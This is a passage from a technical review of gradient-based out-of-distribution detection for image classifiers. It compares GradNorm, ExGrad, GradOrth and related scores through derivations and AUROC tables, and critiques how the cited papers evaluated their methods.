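$$J = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\Big[\,y_j\log\sigma(z_j) + (1-y_j)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_j)\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the sigmoid function, turns one logit into a probability without looking at the others. The 2020 paper doesn't name the sigmoid, but it applies the loss to logits, which is how this loss normally works. Its printed formula also lacks the minus sign, which makes no difference to a norm. With all ones as the target, the second term disappears and the loss becomes the average of $-\log\sigma(z_j)$.

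The detector has two fully connected layers and needs training. Lee and AlRegib computed gradient vectors for the test images of the ID and OOD datasets, then used 40% of the vectors for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing. The table gives their AUROC values for a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, next to those for MSP and the full Mahalanobis method.

| ID set | OOD set | MSP | Mahalanobis | Gradient detector |
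|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.30 | 97.10 | 99.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.06 | 99.68 | 93.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 92.79 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.50 | 95.05 | 99.79 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 83.69 | 99.23 | 99.77 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 82.85 | 99.54 | 99.93 |

The detector that reached 99.84% on SVHN had trained on thousands of SVHN images labeled as OOD. The figure therefore measures how well a classifier can tell CIFAR-10 gradients from SVHN gradients once it has examples of both. A detector in real use doesn't have examples of the OOD inputs it will receive, and MSP had none in this comparison.

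A detector trained this way can also use differences that have nothing to do with unfamiliar classes. Lee and AlRegib trained another detector to separate clean CIFAR-10 images from slightly corrupted copies, and it reached an AUROC of 99.95% at the mildest of five levels of lens blur. Slightly blurred images still count as in-distribution, so the gradients evidently carry a lot of information about image processing.

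The results in the table don't show that OOD gradients are larger, either, because the detector would do just as well if they were smaller, or larger in some layers and smaller in others. The evidence that they are larger comes from a separate experiment, in which Lee and AlRegib trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST digits and plotted gradient norms for MNIST and four other datasets. The norms were clearly smaller for MNIST, while the loss values of the datasets overlapped. But the plots show averages per class, which hide the spread between individual images, and grey digits are very easy to tell from colour photographs.

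### Later versions of the method

Lee and AlRegib next used the same gradient vectors in *Open-Set Recognition with Gradient-Based Representations* (2022), where a detector rejects unknown classes while the classifier continues to label the known ones. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) addresses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, their detector had an AUROC of 95.82% for the PGD attack, against 75.98% for the Mahalanobis method. For the simpler FGSM attack, it scored lower than Mahalanobis, with 93.45% against 99.95%. Each detector was again trained on examples of the attack it would face. The paper also repeats the 2020 OOD experiments, and the result for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet rises from 93.18% to 96.92%, while the baseline figures are unchanged.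 The paper doesn't explain the difference.

In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) define a network's "purview" as the extra capacity it would need to represent inputs unlike its training data. They expect networks trained on simple data to have few features, and therefore a large purview and large gradients on OOD images. Consistent with this, the gap between ID and OOD gradients in their plots was widest for a network trained on MNIST and narrower for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the ImageNet network classified only 32% of its test images correctly, so poor training rather than richer features could have narrowed the gap.

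The 2023 experiments also include harder OOD sets. These are the AUROC values for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD set | MSP | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 92.09 | 99.90 |
| LSUN, fixed | 89.92 | 92.23 |
| ImageNet, resized | 91.50 | 96.88 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 89.60 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.71 | 85.78 |

The "fixed" sets contain the same two image collections, downsized more carefully. The gradient detector loses almost eight points on them and MSP only about two, so the detector had probably learned to recognise traces of the original resizing. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, the detector does worse than MSP even though it was trained on CIFAR-100 images. The gap is wider with a DenseNet, another convolutional architecture, where the detector scores 82.12% and MSP scores 87.92%. GradNorm, which was not trained on OOD examples, scores between 38% and 98% in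 the same comparison.

Lee, Lehman and colleagues tested some detectors on attacks left out of training, which is closer to real use. A detector trained on the BIM attack reached 94.98% on the quite different C&W attack, compared with 97.07% for a detector trained on C&W. On the "semantic" attack, performance dropped from 90.15% to 60.50%. How much a detector's performance drops on new anomalies thus depends heavily on which anomalies it was trained on.

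They also tried other labels. With a label of all ones, the AUROC was 99.90% on SVHN and 96.88% on resized ImageNet. With the network's predicted class as the target, it was 99.84% and 95.09%. The label for the predicted class contains exactly one 1, so it isn't a confounding label. A trained detector can evidently get most of its accuracy from an ordinary label, so the high scores are weak evidence for the reasoning about "cars" and missing features.

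### Replacing the OOD examples with noise

Huang and colleagues objected that a detector trained on the OOD test data can overfit to it, and they didn't consider the two methods directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, they retrained Lee and AlRegib's detector on their own ImageNet classifier, using uniform random noise as the OOD examples. Each cell gives FPR95 (with ID as the positive class), then AUROC.

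| OOD set | Noise-trained detector | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 75.49 / 72.30 | 50.03 / 90.33 |
| SUN | 73.82 / 82.61 | 46.48 / 89.03 |
| Places | 87.90 / 74.00 | 60.86 / 84.82 |
| Textures | 43.39 / 84.16 | 61.42 / 81.07 |
| Average | 70.15 / 78.27 | 54.70 / 86.31 |

GradNorm's average FPR95 is about 15 points lower than the noise-trained detector's, but the noise-trained detector does clearly better on Textures. This may be because close-ups of surfaces resemble noise more than plants or street scenes do, though nobody has tested that explanation here. MSP on the same network has an FPR95 of 76.96% and an AUROC of 79.29%; the noise-trained detector has a lower FPR95 and a slightly lower AUROC.

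The missing OOD examples can't explain the whole drop from above 99% on SVHN to an average of 78%, because the ImageNet task is also much harder. Noise is also a weak substitute for real OOD images, because it looks so unlike a photograph that a detector can separate the two without learning a boundary that would help with real OOD images. The experiment shows fairly well how the method performs when no realistic OOD examples are available, but it provides little evidence about whether all-ones gradients contain useful information.

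### Four losses at the logits

GradNorm's factorisation holds for any loss. The L1 norm of the last-layer weight gradient is $U$ times the L1 norm of $\partial L/\partial z$, and only the second factor depends on the loss.

Besides using the uniform and all-ones targets, the loss can be the cross-entropy for the predicted class $\hat y$, a one-hot target. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) measured uncertainty with norms of the gradient of this loss, either for single layers or for the whole network. *GraN* (2020) used the gradient's L1 norm in each layer to find adversarial and misclassified examples. Both treat a large gradient as a sign of uncertainty. Another choice is the reversed KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \log C - H(p)$, where $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ is the entropy of the output.

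| Loss | Logit gradient for class $j$ | Where the gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)$, uniform target | $p_j - 1/C$ | uniform output |
| Cross-entropy, predicted class | $p_j - 1$ if $j = \hat y$, otherwise $p_j$ | fully confident output |
| Binary cross-entropy, all ones | $(\sigma(z_j) - 1)/C$ | all logits very large |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u)$, reversed | $p_j(\log p_j + H(p))$ | uniform output and fully confident output |

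When the target is the predicted class, its entry contributes $1 - p_{\max}$ to the L1 norm and the other entries together contribute the same amount, so the norm is $2(1 - p_{\max})$. This is large exactly when MSP is small.

Inputs A and B from the worked example, with outputs $(0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)$ and $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, show the reversal. The last column adds an almost certain output, $(0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001)$. All values are L1 norms of the logit gradient.

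| Loss | A | B | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| Predicted class | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| All ones, average logit zero | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Reversed KL | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The confident output A has three times the gradient of B when the target is uniform, but B has four times the gradient of A when the target is the predicted class. For the same network and images, familiar inputs can therefore have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones under one loss and smaller gradients under the other.

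The reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u)$, does not rank inputs consistently by confidence. If the remaining classes share their probability equally, its gradient grows until the top probability is about 0.74 and then shrinks back to zero, so a very familiar image and a completely ambiguous one would both score close to zero. Both divergences measure distance from uniform, but only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)$ keeps a strong gradient when the output is confident.

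### Why the all-ones loss is a different loss

Igoe and colleagues describe the conflict as two opposite intuitions about the same quantity. They say both methods use the cross-entropy, or equivalently the KL divergence, between a uniform distribution and the softmax output. This is correct for GradNorm, but Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy with a target of all ones, which is a different loss. The confusion is understandable because, with ordinary softmax cross-entropy, a target of all ones would give $C$ times the uniform-target loss.

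Adding a constant to every logit shows the difference, because it changes all the sigmoids but not the softmax output. The logits $(2.83, 0, 0, 0)$ produce A's softmax output, and their all-ones gradient has an L1 norm of 0.39. Adding 5 to each logit lowers the norm to 0.005, and subtracting 5 raises it to 0.97. GradNorm's output factor is 1.2 in all three cases.

Softmax training hardly controls this common level. The cross-entropy's logit gradients add up to zero over the classes, so a gradient step on this loss leaves the sum of the class weight vectors $w_j$ unchanged. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Lee, Lehman and colleagues used, shrinks that sum, and with it the average logit, towards zero. The table above therefore assumes an average logit of zero. Under that assumption, the all-ones gradient is slightly larger for the confident output A than for B. This matches GradNorm's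 ordering and is the opposite of what Lee and AlRegib expect.

The larger OOD gradients they measured must then have another source. The average logit may differ between datasets, or the difference in gradients may arise in the features or in the layers below. Lee, Lehman and colleagues compared activation norms in the MNIST network and found that ID and OOD datasets overlapped, which is evidence against activation size being the whole explanation. They didn't distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

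### Uniform and one-hot targets on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues compared a uniform target with a one-hot target at the predicted class on their ImageNet classifier, using the L1 norm for both. As expected from the formulas, ID images had larger gradients than OOD images with the uniform target and smaller gradients with the one-hot target. Huang and colleagues reversed the sign of the one-hot score so that higher values indicated ID images, but its ID and OOD distributions still overlapped heavily. On SUN, FPR95 was 48.35 percentage points lower with the uniform target than with the one-hot target.

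The GradNorm paper attributes the improvement to using information from all labels, but its other results on the same network suggest that the features matter more. GradNorm's FPR95 on SUN is 46.48%, about 48 points lower than the one-hot score's 94.83%. Random scores would give 95%. Without the feature factor $U$, the one-hot score would rank images exactly as MSP does, and MSP has an FPR95 of 79.98%. GradNorm's output factor $V$ alone has an FPR95 of 69.49%. Going from one label to all of them therefore accounts for about 10 of the 48 points. The other 38 come from multiplying by $U$, which makes the one-hot score 15 points worse and the uniform-target score 23 points better.

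ID images tend to have larger features on this network. With the uniform target, the output factor is also larger for ID images, so the two factors reinforce each other. With the one-hot target, the output factor is smaller for ID images, so the two factors have opposite effects. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports a related tendency for ID feature vectors, which typically lie further from the training mean than OOD ones.

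The one-hot target works better when OOD inputs have larger features than in-distribution inputs. With this target, the gradient norms for the three worked inputs are 0.9 for A, 3.0 for B and 6.0 for C, so both OOD inputs are correctly scored as less familiar than A. GradNorm, which uses a uniform target, accepted C because of its large features. Neither target is better for every network, and the ImageNet result depends on the feature norms in that setting.

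The missing feature factor may not be the only reason the KL divergence itself did worse than GradNorm on ImageNet. The divergence averages $-\log p_c$ over all classes, so with 1,000 classes its value depends mostly on the probabilities of the many unlikely classes.

Under the uniform-target loss, which inputs get larger gradients also depends on which parameters the gradient is taken for. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) applies this loss to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it with text descriptions of the classes. The image encoder is frozen, so the gradient is taken for the prompts, which are trainable vectors inside those descriptions. Images of unknown classes had larger gradient norms than images of known classes, the reverse of the order in GradNorm. A uniform output would still give a zero gradient, but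 for any other output the gradient passes back through the text encoder to reach the prompts, so its size no longer splits into a feature norm and a measure of confidence.

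## Other label weightings, and scores that need no gradient

GradNorm gives every label the same weight, $1/C$, even when the classifier assigns almost all of them very low probability. Igoe and colleagues tested other weightings by comparing seven gradient scores, most of which are defined by two choices. The first is whether to weight the labels equally or by the softmax output $p$. The second is whether to average the gradients and then take the norm, as GradNorm does, or to take the norm of each label's gradient and then average the norms.

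At the last layer, each of the four combinations has a short formula. The L1 norm of the weight gradient for a single label $k$ is $2U(1-p_k)$ at $T = 1$, as with the one-hot target.

| Label weights | Order of operations | Last-layer score with the L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| $1/C$ | average, then norm | $U \cdot V$ (GradNorm) |
| $1/C$ | norm, then average | $2U(1 - 1/C)$ |
| $p_k$ | norm, then average | $2U\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$ (ExGrad) |
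| $p_k$ | average, then norm | $0$ |

Averaging the norms with equal weights removes the output from the score, because the terms $1 - p_k$ always sum to $C - 1$. The score is then the feature norm times a constant. Igoe and colleagues list it as one of the gradient methods, but at the last layer it ranks inputs exactly as $U$ does.

### ExGrad and its opposing factors

Igoe and colleagues proposed ExGrad, short for "expected gradient". It averages the gradient norms using the classifier's own probabilities:

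$$S_{\mathrm{EG}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \left\| \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial W} \right\|_1 = 2U \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k(1-p_k) = 2U\Big(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k^2\Big)$$

Each term $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $p_k$. The sum is the probability that two labels drawn independently from $p$ differ. It is zero for a fully confident output and largest for a uniform one, so low values of ExGrad indicate ID inputs.

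With the squared L2 norm in place of the L1 norm, the score becomes $\|h\|_2^2\,(1 - \sum_k p_k^2)$, which has the same output factor but a different measure of feature size.

Treating low scores as a sign of ID inputs is a problem if ID inputs have larger features than OOD inputs, because the variance sum then lowers the ID scores while $U$ raises them. In the earlier example, input A (ID) had $U = 3$ and the output $(0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)$, which gives a variance sum of 0.27 and an ExGrad score of 1.62. Input B (OOD) had $U = 2.5$ and a variance sum of 0.70, so its score is 3.5, and ExGrad ranks the two correctly. If A had the same output but features four times as large, its score would rise to 6.48 and ExGrad would rank it as less familiar than B. GradNorm would still rank A as more familiar, and would separate the two inputs more clearly than before.

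### A gradient that is always zero

The remaining combination weights the gradients by $p$, averages them and then takes the norm. For any input and any set of parameters $\theta$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \nabla_\theta \log p_k = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \nabla_\theta\, p_k = \nabla_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

A score that is zero for every input can't separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, so its AUROC should be 50%. But Igoe and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 72.5% for such a score when the gradient covers all parameters, and 74.1% when it covers only the last layer. They don't explain these figures, and their paper doesn't link to any code of their own.

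Rounding error is a likely cause. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so terms that should cancel can leave a tiny remainder. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a rounding difference in the seventh digit can affect it as much as a real difference. The size of the remainder can depend on the features and the summed gradients, both of which differ between datasets.

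A programming mistake could also produce a non-zero score. If the code differentiates $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ without holding the weights $p_k$ constant, it computes the gradient of the negative entropy, which is generally not zero.

Wang and Ji (2024) later tested the same score in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*. Its AUROC ranged from 30% to 73% over eight dataset pairs, while output entropy reached 98% on pairs where this score was below 50%. That pattern fits rounding error better than an entropy gradient, although it doesn't show what happened in the original experiment. Either way, 72.5% can't be the accuracy of the score as defined.

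### Six pairs of small datasets

The six pairs of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 on which Igoe and colleagues compared $V$ with GradNorm belong to their first experiment. The three pre-trained classifiers came from a public library, and each dataset supplied 10,000 test images. These are the mean AUROCs for the last-layer scores and the output factors, with the standard deviation over the six pairs:

| Score | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
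|---|---|---|
| $U$ alone, from equally weighted gradient norms | 85.0 | 13.5 |
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 9.2 |
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 4.7 |
| Variance sum alone | 93.3 | 6.3 |
| $V$ alone | 93.5 | 6.4 |

The two best scores use only the softmax output. The standard deviations mostly reflect how much harder some pairs are than others, so they don't measure the uncertainty of a difference between two scores. Comparing the scores pair by pair is more useful, and $V$ alone beats ExGrad on five of the six pairs. But these pairs involve only three trained networks, so a lead of one point is weak evidence that $V$ is the better detector in general.

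The two ExGrad factors also counteract each other in the individual pairs. The column headed "$U \times \sum p_k^2$" uses the features multiplied by one minus the variance sum, so that high values of both factors indicate ID.

| ID set | OOD set | $U$ alone | Variance sum alone | $U \times \sum p_k^2$ | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 97.2 | 86.7 | 96.3 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 93.9 | 98.8 | 94.9 | 97.5 |
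| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 88.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.5 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 91.9 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 60.6 | 81.3 | 63.7 | 84.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.7 | 95.6 | 84.4 | 93.1 |

The results for $U$ alone closely follow those of a product in which high values mean ID, so ID inputs appear to have larger features in all six pairs. ExGrad therefore multiplies a factor that is higher for ID inputs by one that is higher for OOD inputs, and it does worse than the variance sum alone on five pairs. The clearest case is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where $U$ alone separates the datasets almost perfectly and ExGrad has the lowest AUROC of the four scores.

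The losses are small because the variance sum varies so much between confident outputs. For example, when an output divides all the probability between two classes, the variance sum is 0.02 if the top probability is 0.99 and 0.18 if it is 0.9. A moderate difference in feature size cannot outweigh this ninefold difference.

### Feature norms and output scores on ImageNet

The second experiment uses the same ImageNet classifier and four OOD sets that Huang and colleagues used. Igoe and colleagues took four scores computed from the network's output and multiplied each by $U$. None of these products requires a backward pass. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four OOD sets.

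| Output score | Alone | Multiplied by $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| $V$ | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
| One minus the variance sum | 79.9 | 74.8 |

The feature norm improves MSP, energy and $V$ on every OOD set. The product of $U$ and energy beats GradNorm on all four sets, by margins from 0.6 points on Textures to 2.3 on Places. ExGrad drops to 69.4%, below the 79.9% that its output factor reaches alone.

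Igoe and colleagues find it unclear why ExGrad and the variance-based product fail, but suspect that the large number of classes contributes. For ExGrad, the opposing factors are enough to explain the direction of the change. ID images have larger features on this network, and multiplying the variance sum by $U$ lowers its AUROC by 8 to 12 points on each OOD set.

The failure of the other product is stranger, because both of its factors rank inputs in the same direction. Its AUROCs on the four sets are 74.8%, 78.7%, 72.9% and 72.9%, each within about half a point of the figure for $U$ alone, so the output factor had almost no effect on the ranking. I would expect a noticeable effect, since $\sum_k p_k^2$ varies with confidence much as MSP does, and multiplying by MSP had a clear effect. If the code averaged the variances over the 1,000 classes instead of adding them, the factor would lie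 between 0.999 and 1. Multiplying by it would then barely change the ranking by $U$, while the factor used alone would still rank inputs normally. The published numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Igoe and colleagues varied the norm of $h$ by itself, combining each of twelve orders from 0 to infinity with each of the four output scores. The best of the 48 combinations was energy times the L0.3 norm, with an average AUROC of 91.7%. Orders below 1 give a larger norm when activity is spread over many features. For example, the vectors $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$ both have an L1 norm of 4, but their L0.3 norms are 4 and about 102.

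They chose this order by looking at the results on the test sets, and acknowledge that this makes the comparison not entirely fair. The 91.7% AUROC is also the best of 48 figures on a single network, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how well the score would do elsewhere. An independent test would have to fix the order first and then measure the AUROC on other data.

The features can also come from layers before the last one. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* ignores the network's output and uses only the norm of the positive activations in one block of layers. To choose the block without OOD data, the method cuts training images into jigsaw pieces and shuffles them. It then picks the block whose norms are largest for the intact images relative to the shuffled ones.

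On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the feature norm of a selected block gave an average FPR95 of 13.53%, compared with 28.65% for the energy score (with ID as the positive class). The method selected the second-to-last block for this network. It was not effective on an ImageNet ResNet-50, so a feature norm alone doesn't replace the output on every network.

### The argument that gradients are unnecessary

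Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm's strength comes solely from combining the features with the output. They start from the last-layer factorisation. Because it is exact, the last-layer gradient adds no information for a detector that already has $h$ and the logits. Lee, Lehman and colleagues' argument that gradients preserve more information than activations because they have as many entries as the parameters therefore does not hold at the last layer.

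They next argue that the KL divergence has no special role, because gradient scores derived in other ways also perform well. This holds on the small datasets but fails on ImageNet, where ExGrad's 69.4% shows how much the choice of score can matter.

They then point out that scores without gradients do better: $V$ alone on the small datasets, and $U$ times energy on ImageNet. These results do show that GradNorm isn't the best combination of features and output. They are less useful for separating gradient methods from other methods, because $U$ times energy is itself a gradient norm for a suitable loss. Write $E$ for the energy score, $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and take $\tfrac12 E^2$ as the loss. Then

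$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\,\tfrac12 E^2 = E\,p_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \left\|\frac{\partial}{\partial W}\,\tfrac12 E^2\right\|_1 = U\,|E|\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j = U\,|E|.$$

Nobody needs to compute the score this way, but the example shows that a last-layer score can belong to both categories.

The final premise, that gradients from the lower layers add little or even do harm, is an empirical claim that the factorisation does not imply. Two images can have the same $h$ and output but different activations in the lower layers, so their gradients there can differ. For evidence, Igoe and colleagues compare shallow and deep gradients on three small networks, including with a purpose-built score called BatchGrad, and cite similar results that Huang and colleagues obtained on ImageNet.

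Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but they argue that existing methods use nothing from them that isn't easier to obtain in another way. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) summarises their position as the view that layer representations can recover most of the information. This is somewhat broader than what Igoe and colleagues tested, since every product in their experiments reduces the last feature vector to a single norm.

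The gradient view gives little guidance about which product to use, because with other averaging rules it leads just as naturally to $U$ alone, to ExGrad and to a score that is always zero. A defender of GradNorm can fairly reply that the idea of using a product came from the gradient, since Huang and colleagues derived $U \cdot V$ from a gradient norm and Igoe and colleagues took their general template from that derivation.

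### Later replies and retests

Wang and Ji object that the softmax output mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, meaning real ambiguity in the data. OOD detection needs epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. They argue that gradients can measure it, and they support ExGrad with an inequality. If small random changes $\Delta$ to the weights turn the output $p$ into $p'$, then to first order

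$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|\Delta\|\big]\,\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_k\|.$$

The left side measures how unstable the prediction is under changes to the weights, and the sum on the right is ExGrad. But the bound is very loose. The divergence's linear term in $\Delta$ contains $\sum_k p_k \nabla_\theta \log p_k$, which is always zero, so the divergence scales roughly with the square of the perturbation's size. Making the perturbation ten times smaller makes the divergence about a hundred times smaller but the bound only ten times smaller. The inequality therefore doesn't show that ExGrad ranks inputs by how unstable their predictions are.

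The same calculation gives better support to another member of the family. If the perturbations are independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the leading term of the expected divergence is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_k\|_2^2,$$

the average *squared* L2 norm under $p$. Igoe and colleagues had tested this score too, and its mean AUROC of 92.1% for all parameters was close to ExGrad's 92.6%.

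Wang and Ji also claim that, with enough training data and a complex enough network, the output's gradients vanish on ID inputs. This can't be true of ambiguous inputs. If an image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the correct probability for each is 0.5, and the derivative of that probability with respect to a weight of the same class is $0.25\,h_i$.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs, and also shows what GradNorm's AUROCs would be if the sign of its score were reversed.

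| ID set | OOD set | $V$ alone | ExGrad | GradNorm, published | GradNorm, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 97.70 | 97.55 | 16.52 | 83.48 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 98.04 | 98.11 | 22.71 | 77.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.04 | 88.87 | 10.73 | 89.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.96 | 88.23 | 10.57 | 89.43 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 89.72 | 88.57 | 24.49 | 75.51 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 89.19 | 88.25 | 25.62 | 74.38 |
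| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 50.35 | 79.99 | 10.67 | 89.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.67 | 76.93 | 27.53 | 72.47 |

The published GradNorm values are far below 50% on every pair. Wang and Ji treat each score as a measure of uncertainty, so they appear to have read large gradients as a sign of OOD data, whereas GradNorm treats them as a sign of in-distribution data. With the sign reversed, GradNorm does slightly better than ExGrad on both CIFAR-10 pairs and much better on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The reversal also removes most of the large improvement over GradNorm that Wang and Ji report for their own method, REGrad.

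On the classifiers with ten classes, $V$ alone is about as good as ExGrad, which agrees with Igoe and colleagues. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, $V$ does no better than chance, and ExGrad scores 30 to 35 points higher. This is the strongest result here against relying on the output alone, but it doesn't show that a detector needs gradients, because Wang and Ji did not test the feature norm alone. Their definition of ExGrad covers all the parameters, so the gain could come from the lower layers, which the last-layer formula leaves out.

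Another retest confirms ExGrad's weakness on ImageNet. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 75.07% for ExGrad and 87.34% for GradNorm with a ResNet-50. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the two were almost equal, at 89.23% and 88.76%, while MSP had 74.36%. Such similar gains over MSP are surprising if both scores use only the last layer, because larger ID features should help GradNorm and hurt ExGrad. A difference in the layers used or in the sign of the score might explain the similarity.

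GradOrth itself fits the argument of Igoe and colleagues better than its name suggests. It collects feature vectors from a small sample of ID images, finds the directions that account for most of their size, and projects each test image's last-layer gradient onto those directions. If $P$ is that projection and $g$ the logit gradient, the score is

$$\|g\,(Ph)^\top\|_2 = \|g\|_2\,\|Ph\|_2,$$

again a feature norm times an output factor. The feature norm now counts only the part of $h$ that lies in directions typical of ID data. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, GradOrth reached 96.31%, nine points more than GradNorm, though it also uses an L2 norm and needs ID images, so the projection may not account for the whole gain. Igoe and colleagues had named better feature terms as a promising way forward.

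Other researchers object to reducing the gradient to a norm. *GROOD* (2023) argues that the full gradient vector also captures differences in direction between ID and OOD inputs. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compresses the gradients and feeds them to another network. A full vector can separate inputs that a single norm cannot. For an ordinary linear last layer, though, the gradient's direction depends only on the directions of $h$ and the logit gradient, so a detector could use those two vectors instead.

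## Which layers to differentiate, and what it costs

Gradients for the layers below the last one might separate familiar from unfamiliar images in ways that $h$ and $p$ cannot, but they take much more computation.

Huang and colleagues compared gradients from different depths of their ImageNet classifier, using GradNorm's loss throughout. The classifier's hidden layers form four blocks, and block 1 is nearest the image. The figures are averages over the four OOD sets, with ID as the positive class for FPR95.

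| Parameters in the gradient | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 86.31 | 54.70 |
| Block 4 | 85.11 | 65.07 |
| Block 3 | 78.11 | 71.73 |
| Block 2 | 76.63 | 74.34 |
| Block 1 | 76.41 | 73.52 |
| All parameters | 81.14 | 69.35 |

The last layer has the lowest FPR95 by more than ten points, although block 4's AUROC is almost as high. Blocks 1 to 3 have lower AUROCs than both the output factor $V$ alone (81.66%) and MSP (79.29%), even though the gradient in every block starts from the same output.

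Huang and colleagues compared layers on one network, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that the last layer always gives the best results. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that the best subset of parameters can differ between models, though their detector measures how much of the gradient lies in directions typical of the training classes, not the gradient's norm.

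### How a gradient forms below the last layer

Consider the fully connected layer just below the last one. It receives activations $a$, computes a value $s_m$ for each of its units, and applies a ReLU to produce the feature $h_m$. Backpropagation gives each unit an error $\delta_m$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_m$. With GradNorm's loss at $T = 1$,

$$\delta_m = \sum_{j=1}^{C} W_{mj}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right) \text{ if } s_m > 0, \qquad \delta_m = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

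The gradient for the weight from input $i$ to unit $m$ is $a_i\delta_m$, so the L1 norm for this layer is $\|a\|_1\|\delta\|_1$. The norm still splits into two factors, but the second now depends on the last layer's weights and on which units are active, as well as on confidence.

Input A from the earlier examples had features $(2, 0, 1)$ and the logit gradient $(0.6, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2)$. Suppose the weights to the four classes are $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ from its first feature and $(0.83, 0, 0, 0)$ from its third, which reproduces A's output. The errors are then 0.6 for the first unit, zero for the second because it is inactive, and 0.5 for the third. If the activations entering the layer are $(1, 2)$, the L1 norm is $3 \times 1.1 = 3.3$.

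At each lower layer, backpropagation multiplies the error by another set of weights and another pattern of active units. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a confident output doesn't guarantee a large gradient in the lower layers. A uniform output still makes every gradient zero.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so its gradient is a sum over positions. Contributions of opposite sign cancel before the norm takes absolute values. If a weight contributes 0.5 at one position and −0.5 at another, its gradient is zero. The layer's gradient norm therefore doesn't generally factor into an activation norm and an error norm.

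### What happens when one sum covers every layer

The L1 norm over several layers is the sum of the layers' L1 norms, so layers with many weights tend to dominate it. Suppose one layer has a million weights with gradients of 0.001 each, and another has ten thousand weights with gradients of 0.01 each. The first layer adds 1,000 to the total and the second adds only 100, even though the second layer's gradients are ten times as large. Each layer would add 1 to a squared L2 norm.

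A standard-width ResNet-101 has about 44.5 million weights, with roughly 26 million in block 3, 15 million in block 4, and only 2 million in the last layer. The all-parameter score should therefore behave mostly like the scores from blocks 3 and 4, and its FPR95 and AUROC do lie between theirs. The last-layer gradient is part of the sum, but probably too small a part to affect the ranking much.

A layer's effect on the ranking depends on how much its contribution to the score varies between images. This variation depends on the scale of the layer's gradients as well as its number of weights, and gradient scale can differ greatly between layers. Rescaling a ReLU feature also shifts the balance between layers without changing any prediction. If the feature becomes ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, the gradients of the outgoing weights grow tenfold and those of the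 incoming weights shrink tenfold.

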